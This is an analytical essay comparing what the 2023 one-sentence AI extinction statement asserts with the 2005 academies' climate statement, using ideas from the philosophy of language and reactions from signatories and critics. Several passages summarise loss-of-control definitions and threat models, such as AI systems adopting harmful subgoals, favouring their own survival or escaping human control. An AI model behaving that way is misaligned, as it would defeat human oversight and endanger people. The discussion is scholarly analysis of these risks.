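# What AI extinction statements assert, compared with scientific statements on human-caused climate change

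## What a statement must say before experts can agree on it

AI extinction statements are short public declarations in which researchers, executives and other public figures warn that artificial intelligence could end human life. The best known is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Scientific bodies have issued statements on human-caused climate change for much longer. People cite both kinds of statement to show what experts think, but the two may not record the same kind of agreement.

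In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The sentence then continues: "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." In 2005, the science academies of the G8 nations, Brazil, China and India signed a joint statement on climate change, as the Royal Society's *Global response to climate change* (2005) records. The Independent quoted its central sentence at the time: "most of the warming in recent decades can be attributed to human activities", a conclusion the academies graded as likely. Someone who endorses that sentence accepts that the Earth warmed and that human activities probably caused more than half of the warming, whereas someone who endorses the 2023 statement accepts a recommendation. Working out how much these differ requires a few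 terms from the philosophy of language.

### What a claim rules out

A proposition is what someone asserts with a sentence, and it can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) also describes propositions as the objects of belief. Two people at the same window who say "It is raining" and "il pleut" express the same proposition, so anyone who believes what the first says also believes what the second says. But two people can also sign the same sentence, read it differently, and so agree on very little.

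The propositional content of a statement is what it commits its backers to, and one can measure it by the possibilities it rules out. The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap made this exact. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, where W is the set of all possible worlds (complete ways things might be), the content of a sentence s is the set of worlds in which s is false:

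Cont(s) = {x ∈ W : x ⊢ ¬s}

If we consider only whether it rains on each day of a weekend, there are four possibilities. "It will rain on at least one day" rules out one of them, the dry weekend. "It will rain on Saturday" rules out two, and "it will rain on both days" rules out three. This last forecast is the most informative of the three and the most likely to be wrong. "It will rain or it won't" rules out nothing, so everybody can agree with it without learning anything. A thin statement rules out few possibilities, so people with very different views of the facts can all accept it.

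Speakers also commit themselves to things they never assert. Someone who says that Anna has stopped smoking asserts that she doesn't smoke now and takes for granted, or presupposes, that she once did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) sets out the standard test, which is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question. "Anna hasn't stopped smoking" and "has Anna stopped smoking?" both still imply that she used to smoke. Similarly, someone who asks "should mitigating the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority?", or answers no, has ordinarily granted that there is a risk to mitigate, though not how large it is. A sceptic can reject the presupposition outright ("no, because there is no such risk"), but that takes an extra step.

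"The bridge has a crack in its main beam" is a factual claim, while "the council should close the bridge" is a prescriptive claim. Getting from the first to the second requires a further premise about what matters and the downsides of closing the bridge. Two engineers can therefore agree about the crack but disagree about the closure. They can also agree that the bridge should close without agreeing about the crack. One may want it closed because she expects it to collapse, and the other because he wants the traffic out of town. They could sincerely sign a joint letter calling for the closure, but the council would learn nothing from it about the beam.

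The science academies' 2005 statement on climate change makes its factual and prescriptive claims in separate sentences. It attributes the warming to human activity, and it calls on world leaders to identify cost-effective steps for cutting emissions and to launch a study of targets for greenhouse gas concentrations. A reader can therefore accept the attribution and reject the steps. The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk is a single sentence that asserts only a prescription and presupposes the factual claim that AI poses a risk of extinction.

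### Why weaker claims collect more backers

Claim A entails claim B when B is true in every possibility in which A is true. Rain on both days entails rain on Saturday. The probability of B is then the probability of A plus the probability of whatever cases make B true without A, and that second quantity cannot be negative:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the extension rule and treat it as the most basic qualitative law of probability. It has a consequence for joint statements. Suppose each person accepts a claim when they think its probability reaches their own threshold, say 90 percent, and uses the same threshold for both claims. Anyone who accepts the stronger claim, A, then also accepts B, so B has at least as many supporters as A. This holds for any subject and any group of people whose probabilities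 are coherent, so a drafter can always weaken a claim without losing supporters, and may gain some.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Ten experts are asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and they answer 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60 percent. Each will sign any statement that is consistent with their own estimate.

| Claim | Estimates of those who sign | Signatures |
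|---|---|---|
| The risk is above zero | all except the expert at 0 | 9 |
| The risk is at least 1 percent | 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 7 |
| The risk is at least 10 percent | 10, 15, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Extinction is more likely than not | 60 | 1 |

One newspaper could report that nine in ten experts believe AI might wipe out humanity, while another reports that nine in ten of the same experts reject the view that it probably will. Both reports would be accurate. The nine who signed the weakest claim, that AI might wipe out humanity, give probabilities that differ by a factor of 600, but their signatures don't show this.

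"Mitigating the risk should be a global priority" has no fixed place in this table. The expert at 0.1 percent may sign it because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everyone seems intolerable. The expert at 5 percent may refuse, thinking that nobody knows how to reduce the risk or that the money would be better spent on other problems. A probability entails the prescription only when combined with a premise about values and costs, and the prescription itself implies only that the risk exists, not how large it is. People also decline to sign statements they believe because they find the wording too weak or dislike the other signatories.

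The rule also assumes that people's probability judgments are coherent, which they are only some of the time. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford undergraduates about a runner whose best mile that season was 4:06. Nobody ranked a mile under 4:00 as likelier than a mile under 4:06. But 76 percent ranked the combination of a second half-mile under 1:55 and a mile under 4:00 above one of its two parts. Professionals made the same kind of error at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Some participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, while others estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. Extra detail cannot raise a probability, but here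 it more than tripled the estimate because it supplied a story. Nested thresholds like those in the table are fairly safe from this error, since anyone can see that 10 is more than 1. A survey that describes a vivid route to extinction is more prone to it, and may well draw higher figures than one that names only the outcome.

A list of signatures also does not establish a consensus, which is the agreement of nearly all qualified experts on a stated proposition. It shows how many people signed, but not what share of the experts agree. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact, but this does not establish how many others read the sentence and declined. The release does mention that leaders from Meta had not signed. The signatories also range from AI scientists to figures such as Bill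 Gates and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, whose support may matter politically but does not measure opinion among AI researchers. Institutional endorsement differs from both a signature list and a consensus. The American Meteorological Society's *Endorsement of the 'Joint Academies' Statement* (2005) records a decision by the society's council, with no figure for how many members agreed. To establish a consensus, somebody has to fix the proposition, decide who counts as qualified, and find out what all of those people, or a fair sample of them, believe.

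### Six questions for every text

The entailment rule ranks two claims only when one entails the other. A sentence about the causes of past warming neither entails nor follows from a sentence about AI policy, so the rule cannot show which asserts less. Six questions, the same for every statement, show how much each one specifies. A flood warning illustrates what an answer to each question looks like.

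1. **What happens?** "The river will rise" leaves far more open than "the river will top the wall at the mill".
2. **How likely is it?** A percentage answers this, and so does a word with an agreed numerical meaning. "Could" and "may", taken literally, exclude little more than a probability of zero.
3. **By when?** A forecaster who gives no date can be early but never wrong.
4. **Through what cause?** Snowmelt and a failing dam call for different precautions, and someone who expects the one may think the other absurd.
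5. **On what evidence?** Gauge readings upstream are open to checking by people who distrust the forecaster. An answer here adds little to what the forecaster predicts, but it gives others a reason to believe it.
6. **What finding would show it false?** For the flood it might be a dry wall on Saturday morning.

The last question comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that every genuine scientific theory forbids something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which one can restate as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Popper also thought science should prize claims with high content, even though they are improbable, because those are the ones observation can test severely. He accepted that in practice a single contrary observation is never enough to overturn a theory.

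Claims about probability are harder to refute. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of a flood on Saturday and the day stays dry, that doesn't refute the forecast, but a long run of such forecasts with hardly any floods would be strong evidence against the method. Estimates of human extinction risk can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Such estimates can still be meaningful, but anyone who wants to test one has to examine its premises, such as what AI systems will be able to do and whether people could stop them.

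Saying what happens requires consistent meanings for "extinction" and "existential catastrophe". In its plain sense, extinction means that no human being remains alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity is bound to end at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. Humans might also be succeeded by other beings, perhaps artificial ones, who think and feel. Greaves therefore considers a definition that refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". A world in which sentient machines flourish after the last human has died would count as extinction in the plain sense but not under that definition. The plain sense, with "premature" understood, is the natural reading of a public warning about extinction from AI. Existential catastrophe is normally a broader term that also covers, for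 instance, permanent worldwide dictatorship or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Signing a statement about extinction does not commit a person to any claim about those outcomes.

The other term, loss of control, means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. Definitions differ on whether regaining control must be impossible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also include cases in which it is possible but "extremely costly", while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the wording "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, found no common definition, and sorted the cases by how severe and how lasting they are. The top of their scale is "strict" loss of control, with human extinction as the standard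 case. They also quote looser definitions, including one from a US Senate bill that, read literally, covers any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Almost any engineer would agree that loss of control in that sense is common and will happen again, but the same prediction in the strict sense is a forecast of human extinction. Under the first definition, neither term entails the other, because people could permanently lose control of AI systems and survive, and people in full control of an AI system could use it to make a pathogen that kills everyone.

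## The 2023 extinction statement and what its one sentence claims

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, a single sentence of 22 words, on 30 May 2023. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by that day, according to the New York Times report of the launch, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They signed only the sentence, with no report or list of references, so anyone who wants to know what they agreed on has to start with its wording.

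### Phrase by phrase

The statement opens with "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", which presupposes that the risk exists. It gives no probability, so a risk of one in ten thousand qualifies as well as a risk of one in two. It also gives no date, so people who expect the danger within five years and people who expect it in a century can both sign. The word "human" is missing too, though readers on all sides seem to have assumed that the statement means human extinction.

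The phrase "from AI" could refer to a machine acting against everyone's wishes or to a person using AI to make a weapon. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) calls the wording ambiguous but takes it to imply "an autonomous rogue agent". Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, gave journalists examples that included malicious people. Someone who fears engineered viruses but finds the idea of rogue AI absurd can therefore sign the statement, as can someone with the opposite view.

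Mitigating a risk means making the bad outcome less likely or less severe. An international ban on advanced AI might do that, and so might funding a few doctoral students. The words "should be" make the sentence a prescriptive claim, but it isn't addressed to anyone and mentions neither governments nor companies. Chief executives who signed it, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, can therefore hold that the world should make this a priority without promising anything about their own companies.

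The next phrase, "a global priority", can be read loosely or strictly. The indefinite article allows for any number of priorities, and each of the United Nations' seventeen Sustainable Development Goals is a global priority in some sense. On this reading, almost anyone who grants that the risk exists and that something can be done about it will agree with the statement. Critics of the statement read the phrase more strictly. Lazar and his co-authors reserve it for the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, and Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, think it suggests "one of society's highest priorities". On that reading, agreeing means ranking extinction from AI above most of what governments now spend their time on.

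The last phrase, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", may mean only that AI belongs on the same list as those two, or that it deserves a similar place on the list. The grammar allows both readings, but the choice of examples suggests the second, since "alongside other risks such as asthma and house fires" would have the same grammar and far less force. If the phrase does compare size, it could be comparing the dangers or the efforts to reduce them. A person who thinks governments do very little about future pandemics commits to very little by asking for the same effort on AI.

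Here are the answers that the statement gives to the six questions.

| Question | Answer in the 22 words |
|---|---|
| What happens? | Extinction |
| How likely is it? | No figure; the risk is above zero |
| By when? | No date |
| Through what cause? | AI, with no mechanism |
| On what evidence? | None |
| What finding would show it false? | None named |

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement did not say what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, how to reduce them, or who should do it. The complaint about severity is only half right, because no outcome for humanity is more severe than extinction, but the statement does not say how probable that outcome is.

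The gap in the evidence row is the easiest to overlook, because in practice readers take the list of names as evidence. A reader who respects Geoffrey Hinton's judgment gains a reason to worry, but no premise to check. On the last row, the statement gives no date by which anything had to happen, so reaching 2050 safely would not refute it. As with any other prescription, critics can challenge it only by showing that the premise is mistaken or that the effort would do more good elsewhere.

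### Why the drafters kept it short

Hendrycks told Roose that the drafters kept the text brief to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He said they had decided against "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because such a list "dilutes the message". Few people at the leading laboratories had signed an open letter in March that called for a six-month pause on developing the largest AI models.

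Simple arithmetic supports the decision. Suppose that each of thirty proposals appeals to 95 percent of the people asked, and that their opinions on one proposal are independent of their opinions on the others. The share who accept all thirty is then

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about one person in five. Real opinions cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher.

The Center for AI Safety gave two further aims in the preamble on the statement's web page. It wrote that people could find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement should help them do so. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take such risks seriously.

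Common knowledge, in the technical sense, is more than something everyone knows. If a manager tells ten employees in ten private conversations that their office will close, all ten know it. But none of them knows that the others know, so each keeps quiet at lunch. If the manager announces the closure at a meeting, each employee also knows that the others heard it, knows that the others know this too, and so on without end. With E(p) standing for "everyone knows that p", common knowledge of p is the whole series:

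C(p) = E(p) and E(E(p)) and E(E(E(p))) and …

Few people think past the second step, but that step is often enough to get them talking. Hendrycks thought AI researchers were in the same position as the employees before the meeting. He told Roose that many of them would express concern privately, while people in the field still believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

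Hendrycks also planned the order in which he approached potential signatories. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalled sorting them by how many of their friends would have to sign first. Some needed none, some two or three, and some seven. He worked through them in that order over about a month, and he thinks that emailing everybody at once "would have completely failed".

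In a hypothetical group of twelve researchers, three will sign a statement without seeing any other names, four will sign once they see three names, and five will sign once they see seven. If all twelve get the same email at the same time, with no names attached, only three sign. If the organiser asks the first three, then shows their names to the next four, and then shows all seven names to the last five, all twelve sign. The number of signatures can therefore differ even if the researchers' views on AI are identical.

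This is a sensible way to organise a public declaration, but it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of opinion, because the finished list doesn't show why people signed. A person who waited for seven friends may have held the belief all along but feared ridicule, which is the obstacle the preamble describes, or may have had no firm view until the seven names persuaded them.

The list made it common knowledge that these people had signed. Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, went further, telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that it was now common knowledge "that the threats from AI are real", as Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. But it can be common knowledge that hundreds of experts are worried without it being settled whether they are right, just as the employees at the meeting can all know what the manager announced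 and still doubt that the office will close.

### From the sentence to the headlines

The Center for AI Safety, which publicized the statement, was the first to make its claim stronger. It headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This headline compares the risks themselves, whereas the signatories had compared only their priority. Someone who thinks nuclear war is by far the greater danger would have to reject the headline, but might well sign the statement because AI is a young field that is easy to influence and so deserves priority too.

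In the release, Hendrycks pointed to international cooperation on nuclear risks and said that "the same level of effort" was necessary for future AI systems. This settles the ambiguity of "alongside" in favour of equal effort. He told ABC in Australia that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". The word "serious" is neither in the statement nor implied by it. This was Hendrycks's own view, but readers could easily mistake it for what the signatories had agreed on.

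News editors reworded the statement in several ways. In the New York Times headline, industry leaders warn that AI "poses" a risk of extinction, and in the BBC's, experts warn that AI "could lead to extinction". Both turn the statement's presupposition, that the risk exists, into the main claim. The inference is fair, but it changes the emphasis. One newspaper ran the Associated Press story by O'Brien (2023) under the headline *Experts: AI raises the risk of extinction*. An increase in the risk is close to the same claim if AI adds to whatever other dangers humanity faces.

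Other versions went beyond the statement. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) put the risk "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare", and the New York Times article opens with almost the same comparison. *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, 2023), from ABC News in the United States, opens with a "threat of mass extinction", though biologists use "mass extinction" for the loss of many species at once. Two years later, the publisher's description of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had both signed the statement, mentioned an open letter warning of "a serious risk of human extinction".

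The journalists took the comparison of risks from the press release. They also had no shorter way to convey the news that the heads of leading AI companies had connected their own product with human extinction. Politicians also took notice. In a newsletter the following week, the Center for AI Safety reported that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had shared the statement and written that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Only a few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction from AI.

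### Bruce Schneier's second thoughts

The headlines surprised at least one signatory, Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. He had signed the statement before its release, and on 1 June, two days after it came out, he wrote in a blog post titled *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, one worth taking seriously without panic, and he had believed the statement meant this.

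He traced his misreading to a talk he had given at a security conference in April, on how humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of governance. In it he listed AI with synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and other technologies where hacking and bad incentives could have catastrophic consequences, and he saw the same grouping in the statement. He recalled thinking that the world could surely put as much work into AI risk as into future pandemics, and that this was "a really low bar". He concluded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and less to the comparisons, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

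Schneier says he read the statement carelessly, but its wording makes that easy to do. People examine a sentence's main claim more closely than its assumptions, and the main claim here is about priorities. The extinction risk is part of the sentence's subject, so a reader who already agrees with the recommendation can overlook it. Schneier also had a reason to agree that didn't depend on expecting human extinction. He worries about catastrophes involving AI and robots because such systems act directly on the physical world, and because they are vulnerable to what he calls class breaks, in which a single flaw exposes every system of the same type.

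He might have meant "I don't think AI poses a risk" in the sense that the probability is too small to bother with, which is how people often talk about risks. In that case he did, strictly speaking, accept the presupposition that there is a risk. But it would be strange to make a probability that small a global priority, so this reading makes his signature consistent with the presupposition but hard to reconcile with the recommendation.

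The preamble, however, describes Schneier well. It refers to people who take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", without mentioning extinction, and he does take catastrophic AI risk seriously. The organisers could correctly count him among them and still mislead readers who assumed he fears extinction.

Schneier's later endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not show that he changed his mind. The book, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. Schneier's endorsement on their website calls the book sober and readable, refers to "the very real risks of AI", and says that "both skeptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments". He does not place himself in either group, and the risks he calls real need not include extinction. Endorsing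 the book did not require accepting its title. Another endorser on the page, the retired general Jack Shanahan, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of the book's authors work, presented Schneier's endorsement before publication in *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy, readers of Schneier's blog were surprised to see his name. A member of the book team replied that they would have bet on him disagreeing, but that he had liked the book "at least enough to blurb it".

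What Schneier wrote and said between and after these two episodes gives little sign that his view changed. In September 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) divided the participants in the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. It accused the doomsayers of "hype about hypothetical existential risks", but said that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand. In July 2026 Bouček (2026), in *Bruce Schneier: Don't Entrust Your Secrets to AI*, asked him about the biggest new security risks from AI agents, systems that take actions on their own. He named agents that do what people want in ways they never intended. He also said that power was accruing to large American AI monopolies, and that he would break up the technology monopolies if he could take one measure worldwide. Neither Bouček nor Schneier raised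 extinction in the interview, so Schneier's words of June 2023 remain his clearest answer.

This is one case among more than 350 signatories, so it does not show that signatories commonly misread the sentence. Many of them had warned of extinction in their own words. The case does show how widely the signatories' views vary, since Schneier signed alongside Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the present course leads to everyone's death.

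### Cristianini asks for a pathway

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence, objected in the week of the launch that the statement didn't explain its main term. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, he wrote that he knew and respected many of the signatories, but that they had offered "no tangible scenario" for how extinction might happen, which left the public alarmed and with nothing to do about it.

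Cristianini also looked for an extinction scenario on the Center for AI Safety's website, which listed eight broad categories of risk, such as weaponisation, manipulation of the news and support for oppressive regimes. He thought only weaponisation had an evident connection with extinction, and the main example there was the design of chemical weapons, which are already banned. He could not see how the other risks would lead to the death of eight billion people, and he thought it was up to those making the claim to explain how. He also recalled a US Senate hearing two weeks earlier, where Altman was asked twice for his worst-case scenario and finally gave one far short of extinction, saying he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

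In an email to CBS News, Hendrycks wrote that malicious people could use AI to design bioweapons "more lethal than natural pandemics", or could deliberately release AI systems that try to harm humanity. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that he also mentioned in the email that growing dependence on AI could make it unrealistic simply to shut the systems down. DW reported that, shortly before the launch, the Center for AI Safety had summarised four routes to harm proposed by Yoshua Bengio. A person might give an AI system a destructive instruction, someone might specify its goal badly, the system might adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless goal, or something like natural selection might favour AI systems that put their own survival first.

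These replies show that the signatories were not silent for lack of ideas, but they answer only part of the objection. Hendrycks wrote to CBS about "societal-scale risks", but a weapon can be deadlier than any natural pandemic and still leave most people alive. Bengio's routes explain how an AI system might come to have goals that conflict with ours, but not how that conflict would lead to human extinction.

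A more general reply is that one can judge a danger without knowing how it will unfold. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will bring it about. If future AI systems are far better than people at planning, the argument goes, it is a mistake to ask for the exact sequence of events. The analogy has an obvious weakness. We know how beginners fare against grandmasters because they have played many games, and both players start with the same pieces. It is disputed whether an AI system would start with resources comparable to people's.

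Richards and colleagues tried to answer that question later in 2023, and their essay shows how much there is to dispute once the details are given. They start from the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting and over-consumption, or changing the environment. They argue that none of these fits current AI, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. To do without people, an AI system would first need mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories that run with no human labour. Each step towards such an economy would give people time to notice and intervene. An intelligent system would presumably recognise its dependence and want to keep people alive.

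This is a strong argument against one pathway, in which a prudent machine replaces us. It is weaker against a machine that pursues some goal without regard for its own survival, and it barely applies to a person who uses AI to make a pathogen. Richards and colleagues treat weapons of mass destruction separately, as a danger with or without superintelligence. A signatory who had pathogens in mind could accept their whole analysis of machines and still endorse the statement, because it names no pathway and refuting any single one does not refute it.

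### Lazar, Howard and Narayanan say no

On the day of the launch, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society, published a reply attacking the recommendation. They accepted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps raised the probability of a future AI system wiping out humanity, but they were "not convinced that mitigating this risk is a global priority".

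Their main reason is urgency. In May 2023 the Covid pandemic was still going on, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and dangerous climate change, which the statement omits, had very likely begun. Lazar and colleagues ask whether extinction from AI is equally pressing. They argue that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the danger instead depends on a scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee, harms that AI already causes should come first. They thought most signatories believed the second, but they could only guess, because the statement gives no date.

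Lazar and colleagues also worried about who would benefit. They argued that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously will be able to do great damage long before a machine can do it unaided, so focusing on rogue machines may draw attention away from the people who control the technology. The executives who had signed were also proposing regulations that could entrench their own companies, and Lazar and colleagues compared them to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

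The Center for AI Safety had anticipated the point about urgency in its press release, where Hendrycks argued that few people gave pandemics much thought before Covid and that it was "not too early" to set up institutions for AI. This is a reasonable answer, because urgency depends on when work has to begin as well as on when the harm arrives. If it takes fifteen years to negotiate and enforce a treaty, a danger fifteen years away is urgent now. Lazar and colleagues could reply that nobody knows what such a treaty should contain while the dangerous systems remain unknown, and that regulators learn to handle future systems by handling present ones. But they also call for institutions that reduce today's risks and prepare for new ones, so the practical difference is smaller than the titles of the two texts suggest.

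In the following week's newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people did not have to choose between addressing extinction and addressing AI's other risks, such as misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation, because some remedies address many of them. It cited a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, to make developers legally liable for harms their systems cause. The center said this liability would cover both copyright infringement and help with chemical weapons. The center also supported the institute's call for people to be able to override automated decisions.

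Richards and colleagues think this is too simple. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers can study a limited number of problems, so a new priority takes time and money from the old ones. Some remedies also conflict. Limits on publishing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but they could also hamper efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies. The two sides disagree more about how policy works than about AI. Richards and colleagues expect attention to one risk to crowd out attention to the others, while the other side expects a government that learns to regulate AI for one reason to get better at regulating it for all of them. Both have a plausible example, open models for Richards and colleagues and liability for the other side, but neither offers a measurement.

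Richards and colleagues reject the statement in nearly its own words, writing that the danger of a superintelligent AI ending humanity "does not warrant being a global priority" on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They still grant some risk, calling such an extinction "not an impossibility". Other critics question the risk itself. In a response titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, the prominent computer scientist Andrew Ng asked for a conversation about realistic risks, while expressing respect for scientists who had signed.

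Informed people can thus deny the extinction statement without contradicting themselves, which nobody can do with "it will rain or it won't". The statement therefore claims something, though not much. A person who signs it rejects both the view that AI poses no risk of extinction and the view that the risk exists but ranks too low to deserve the world's attention. How much a signer commits to by rejecting the second view depends on how high a global priority has to rank.

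In his 1 June post, Schneier quoted two passages from the reply by Lazar and colleagues and agreed with both, including the claim that more urgent risks deserve more weight. Their recommendations were much the same, but Schneier had signed the statement despite doubting the risk, while Lazar and colleagues had refused to sign even though they allowed that the risk might be growing. Schneier read it as a call for no more effort than the world spends on future pandemics, whereas they read it as a call to place the risk among humanity's most urgent problems.

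## What science academies and societies have asserted about climate change

The climate statement that eleven national science academies published on 7 June 2005 is about a thousand words long, and most of it states what the academies took to be the facts. The 2023 extinction statement left readers to infer what its signatories believed about AI. Farber (2005), in *World scientists statement on global warming*, sent the academies' full text to a mailing list at the time.

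### From thermometers to advice

Under the first heading, "Climate change is real", the academies concede that there will "always be uncertainty" about a system as complex as the climate, but say there is "strong evidence" that significant global warming is occurring. They cite rising air and subsurface ocean temperatures, rising sea levels, retreating glaciers, and changes in many other physical and biological systems. They also make an attribution claim, meaning a claim about how much of an observed change a given cause produced. They say it is likely that most of the warming in recent decades came from human activities, citing the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In that report, "likely" stands for a range of probabilities.

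Under the heading "climate change is real", the academies assert without hedging that people are responsible for some of the change. In a footnote, they adopt the UN climate convention's definition of "climate change" as change that people cause by altering the atmosphere, on top of natural variability. Without that definition, the heading would be hard to deny, because the climate has always changed. The academies add in the text that people are probably responsible for most of the warming. The two claims are consistent, because "most" entails "some".

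The academies then explained that the Earth would be about 30 °C colder without greenhouse gases. They said human activities had raised the concentration of carbon dioxide from 280 parts per million in 1750 to more than 375, the highest level in the 420,000 years for which scientists had reliable measurements. The extra greenhouse gases were making temperatures rise, and the surface had warmed by about 0.6 °C over the twentieth century. The academies also cited the IPCC's projection that temperatures in 2100 would be 1.4 to 5.8 °C higher than in 1990.

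A sceptic who distrusts weather stations can check glaciers instead, and one who blames the Sun for the warming can check measurements of its brightness. In his July testimony to the US Senate, *Current State of Climate Science*, Cicerone (2005) reported that satellites had measured the Sun's brightness for more than two of its 11-year cycles, and that recent analyses provided evidence against any detectable long-term trend.

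Under their second heading, the academies move from fact to prescription, calling the science "sufficiently clear to justify nations taking prompt action". As with the cracked bridge, this step needs a premise about what matters and what action would cost. Their premise, taken from the UN convention, was that a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay a response that will prevent dangerous interference with the climate "at a reasonable cost". They also gave facts relevant to the harm from waiting: carbon dioxide can stay in the air for many decades, and a half-metre rise in sea level would put about 6 million people at risk of flooding in Bangladesh alone. They acknowledged that some regional effects would be beneficial, but thought that larger and faster changes were more likely to be mainly harmful.

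A reader can accept much of the factual part of the academies' statement and still reject its advice. In *The Pickett's Charge of Climate Alarmism*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group, called the rise in carbon dioxide and the 0.6 °C of warming "uncontroversial", but did not apply the word to the attribution claim. It objected that the academies had moved from advice to advocacy, and argued that the money would be better spent on eradicating malaria. The malaria argument challenges the statement's explicit premise about costs.

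The answers to the six questions differ sharply between the factual claims and the advice.

| Question | Warming so far | Warming to come | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens? | About 0.6 °C of warming | 1.4 to 5.8 °C above 1990 | Nations identify steps to cut emissions |
| How likely is it? | "Strong evidence" of warming; "likely" that people caused most of it | No probability for the range | Does not apply |
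| By when? | Over the twentieth century; "recent decades" for the human share | By 2100 | "Prompt", with no deadline |
| Through what cause? | Greenhouse gases from human activities | The same | No policy named |
| On what evidence? | Measurements of air, sea and ice; the IPCC | The IPCC | The facts, and a principle from the UN convention |
| What finding would show it false? | None named, but a natural cause for most of the warming would do it | None named, but temperatures outside the range would count against it | None named |

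The projection's test in the bottom row is harder to interpret than it looks, because future warming depends on how much people emit. A temperature outside the range could mean that the climate models were wrong or that people emitted more or less than the modellers expected.

### Advice that everybody could claim to follow

The academies ended their statement with six requests to world leaders, listed on the Royal Society's page about it. They asked leaders to acknowledge the threat, launch a study of targets for greenhouse gas concentrations, identify "cost-effective steps" towards a substantial long-term reduction in emissions, help developing nations, show leadership in clean energy, and mobilise researchers. A government could meet the literal terms of the third request by identifying steps without taking any. The academies did not say how large a reduction would be substantial, and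 readers can judge what is "cost-effective" by their own estimates of the costs.

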